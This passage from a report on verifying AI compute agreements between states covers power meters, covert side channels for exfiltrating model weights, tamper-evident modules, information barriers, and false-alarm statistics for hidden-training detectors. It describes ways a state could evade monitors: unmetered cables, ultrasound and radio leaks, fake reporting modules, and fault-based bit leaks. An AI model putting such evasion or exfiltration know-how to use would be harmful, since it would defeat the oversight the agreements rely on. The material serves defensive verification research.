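Electricity can bypass a meter through a second cable, a hidden generator or the PCIe slot. The slot can supply up to 75 watts under the PCIe standard, and the coils in both H200 studies did not cover it.

The cooling system offers a cross-check, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat. If 2.4 litres of water per second carry away the 102 kilowatts that the 256 accelerators use, the water leaves about 10 °C warmer than it entered. An extra 16 kilowatts from an unlisted cable would warm it by another 1.6 °C. State B would also have to guard the thermometers and make sure no heat leaves by another route.

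Data can bypass a tap in more ways than electricity can bypass a meter. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveys these routes. An optical fibre is less than a millimetre thick, so it fits inside almost any solid object. Ordinary memory chips have sent 100,000 bits per second by radio through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Ultrasound has carried 17 million bits per second through 6 centimetres of steel, which is fast enough to send a 70-gigabyte model in nine hours. Power cables and cooling water can also carry signals.

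MIRI proposes to limit these channels to a few thousand bits per second instead of trying to block them completely. At 5,000 bits per second, the same model would take more than three years. The maximum rate of a channel is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the range of frequencies the sender can use and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. To limit a range of 1 gigahertz to 1,000 bits per second, State B has to keep the signal about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise.

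A sheet-metal enclosure around a group of eight racks weakens radio signals, and a jammer inside adds noise. State B knows exactly what noise its jammer produces, so it can subtract that noise from what its own antenna picks up and listen for hidden transmitters. Cables, air and water pass through ducts with at least two right-angle bends.

MIRI estimates that the parts would cost less than 1% as much as the cluster, but it based this on three weeks of desk research. The power cables are a weak point. According to Cankaya, the best available filters are mostly handmade, in small numbers. Commercial filters also tend to let through signals in the kilohertz range. Jamming does not work against a hidden fibre, so State B has to find it by inspection.

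Inspectors can look at the outside of the equipment, open a server, X-ray its parts or take some of them apart completely. Each step reveals more but causes more disruption. MIRI is unsure whether even a complete teardown gives inspectors the advantage over a state that hides hardware well.

State A could also replace a module with a copy that always sends reassuring reports. State B can make this harder by casting the electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles and recording the particles' pattern, which would be very difficult to reproduce. Inspectors can also check modules at random, using the same sampling formula as for recomputation. If they check 300 of 100,000 modules and find no fakes, they can be 95% confident only that there are fewer than 1,000 fakes. Checking 3,000 modules would lower that limit to about 100.

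Cankaya's design needs cameras and guards as well as seals and secret keys, because a state can buy the same equipment and practise its attack in private until it works. A fake tap would also have to produce hashes that match data State A can explain months later.

### Monitors that spy

State A has reason to be suspicious too, because State B wants to attach thousands of devices to machines that contain State A's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that both states use the same simple, published design, keep the devices off the internet, and limit how much data each one may send.

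A strict limit on how much data the modules can send protects a model very effectively. If each of 100,000 modules may send one bit per hour, together they can send 300 kilobytes a day, and at that rate sending out a 1-terabyte model would take about 9,000 years. The limit protects training methods less well, because 300 kilobytes is as much text as a short book and a valuable method could fit into a few pages.

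State A should therefore also copy and check everything the modules send, using an optical splitter like the one in the gateway. A malicious module might still hide a message in the exact timing or colour of the light. State A can remove such a message by converting the light into an electrical signal and sending it on as new light at fixed times. State B would then worry that State A had changed the data, so a second splitter returns a copy to State B's module for comparison.

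A device can leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, since the failure itself is a signal, and this leak is hard to close. Cankaya proposes that the states agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate any device that exceeds it. Even a few bits matter in the evaluation room, where the computers handle model weights and customers' conversations. However, the room may hold only three racks and is much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

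### The record of nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem for decades. To confirm that an object is a warhead, they want to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal how the warhead works. Researchers have therefore built "information barriers", devices that analyse the measurement internally and display only a yes or no.

Cankaya cites two examples. CIVET runs jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides can inspect completely. TRIS uses custom hardware whose only function is to analyse a compressed version of the radiation spectrum.

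Neither approach has solved the general problem, and the attempts of the past three decades failed for all but extremely simple chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. A network tap is more complex than those chips because it needs a sophisticated processor just to turn flashes of light into bits.

This record is a strong argument for letting each state check the other's devices rather than waiting for a monitoring chip that both trust. But letting states check each other's devices has no comparable record. Three computers that check each other are also no safer than one if all three have the same flaw, so their makers would have to use separate designs and software.

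### False alarms across 100,000 accelerators

Kimpson measured one false alarm per 8.8 hours on one accelerator. At that rate, 100,000 accelerators would raise about 11,400 false alarms an hour, or 273,000 a day. The measured rate is based on a single alarm, which is weak evidence of the true rate. Kimpson's upper estimate for idle accelerators is 0.6 false alarms per hour, which would mean 60,000 an hour across the data centre.

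If State B's inspectors can investigate ten alarms a day, further tests must dismiss all but one in 27,000 of the false alarms. If a second test wrongly confirms 3% of them, about 8,200 a day remain. A third test with the same error rate leaves 245, and a fourth leaves 7.

Combining tests works only if they make mistakes for unrelated reasons. If 1% of the false alarms come from software updates that confuse every test, at least 2,700 a day will remain no matter how many tests State B adds. Three classifiers that all use the current in the same cable would probably share many more mistakes than a coil and a rerun of the declared work would.

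Pooling the alarms and responding only when many occur at once could help even more. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 32 accelerators would be in alarm at any moment. That number would practically never exceed 80 if the alarms were independent. Hidden training on 2,000 accelerators could push it to about 2,000. State A would have to announce software updates in advance and let State B make new recordings, so that the updates don't look like a large hidden run.

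Kimpson and colleagues pool evidence over time instead. Their building-level detector gives every five minutes of power readings a value p, which is roughly the share of recordings of honest work that look at least as suspicious. It converts this into

e = 1 / (2√p)

and multiplies the results as the day goes on. An unremarkable window with p = 0.25 gives 1 and changes nothing. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, and one with p = 1 halves it. When the total exceeds 1,000, the detector raises an alarm. For honest work, e averages about 1, so the chance that the total ever exceeds 1,000 is at most about 1 in 1,000. In 2,000 simulated honest days, the detector raised three false alarms.

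If State B restarted a test with this error rate every day, one meter for the whole building would raise a false alarm about every three years. Meters on 1,389 racks of 72 accelerators would raise 1.4 false alarms a day, and meters on all 100,000 accelerators would raise 100 a day.

Independence matters here too, because multiplying counts each window as new evidence. A pump that switched on and off once a second might look suspicious in every window, and each window would then strengthen the same false alarm. Missed detections can also persist. Nearly all of the best-disguised training runs that escaped detection for a whole simulated day would have escaped however long the monitoring continued.

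State A can also exploit false alarms. If State B gets used to dismissing alarms as faults, State A risks less by cheating, but if State B treats every fault as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Kimpson suggests that an alarm should start an agreed investigation without counting as proof of a violation, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency treats an anomaly at a nuclear site. Cankaya adds that the procedure has to end with a finding of either error or intent, but leaves open how to guarantee that.

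Evidence from people could help because it fails for different reasons than sensors do. Baker and colleagues propose protected whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff, which need no new technology. An engineer who knows about a second power cable can report it even if the meter doesn't detect it. But State A could tell only a few loyal people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

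### Comparing the options

The table compares the monitoring methods by what State B has to trust, what access it needs, how developed each method was by December 2026, and what each would fail to detect.

| Method | Trusted part | Access needed | Readiness | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory monitor in the package | an interposer or base die, and its assembly | the chip maker's cooperation | simulations of related designs; years away | work that stays on the die |
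| Taps on links | splitters and a small hashing processor | cables, and a guarded building | parts on sale; full gateway only simulated | work inside a group of chips |
| Recomputation | a small comparing processor | State A's records and models, in a sealed room | prototypes for inference | work missing from the records |
| Coil on the supply cable | coil, recorder and classifier | every accelerator or a sample | tests on single accelerators | some disguises, perhaps altered chips |
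| Energy meter | the meter | all power feeds | meters on sale; limits measured on A100s | small hidden loads |
| Signed telemetry | the accelerator and its maker | software on the server | in use, though power readings are unsigned | anything the maker falsifies |
| Timed challenges and memory wipes | a timer and a task generator | computing time and memory | early experiments | work in spare capacity |

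The methods that State B could use soonest tend to be the least precise or to require the most trust. Baker and colleagues expect features built into the chips to give the smallest margins of error eventually, but only if somebody solves their security problems. External devices suit existing chips better. Putting one on each accelerator would mean making and installing millions of sensors, while using one per rack would be cheaper but less accurate.

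### What exists so far

Most of the parts exist, and some have been on the market for years. Cankaya notes that the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have reprogrammed a network switch to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but nobody has yet built such a filter with fixed logic. Cankaya and colleagues' gateway has so far been tested only in a software simulation.

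The research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026. Its report, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), says that many of the approaches were not yet ready for use at scale. Roy Rinberg presented a prototype for recomputing a model's answers despite rounding differences, and other participants discussed early work on power signatures. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring people to build prototype verification systems.

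Nobody appears to have run taps, recomputation and power measurements together on a working cluster, or had a red team try to defeat the combination.

In a later note, Cankaya calls the current design outdated, mainly because zero-knowledge proofs seem closer to practical use than the draft assumed. They could replace the sealed room, since none of State B's machines would need to see the data. In one test that Cankaya cites, a single A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 3,000 proofs a day would occupy 28 A100s full-time, a tiny share of a data centre with 100,000 accelerators. However, frontier models are much larger, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so they do not yet reproduce the exact rounding of the original answers.
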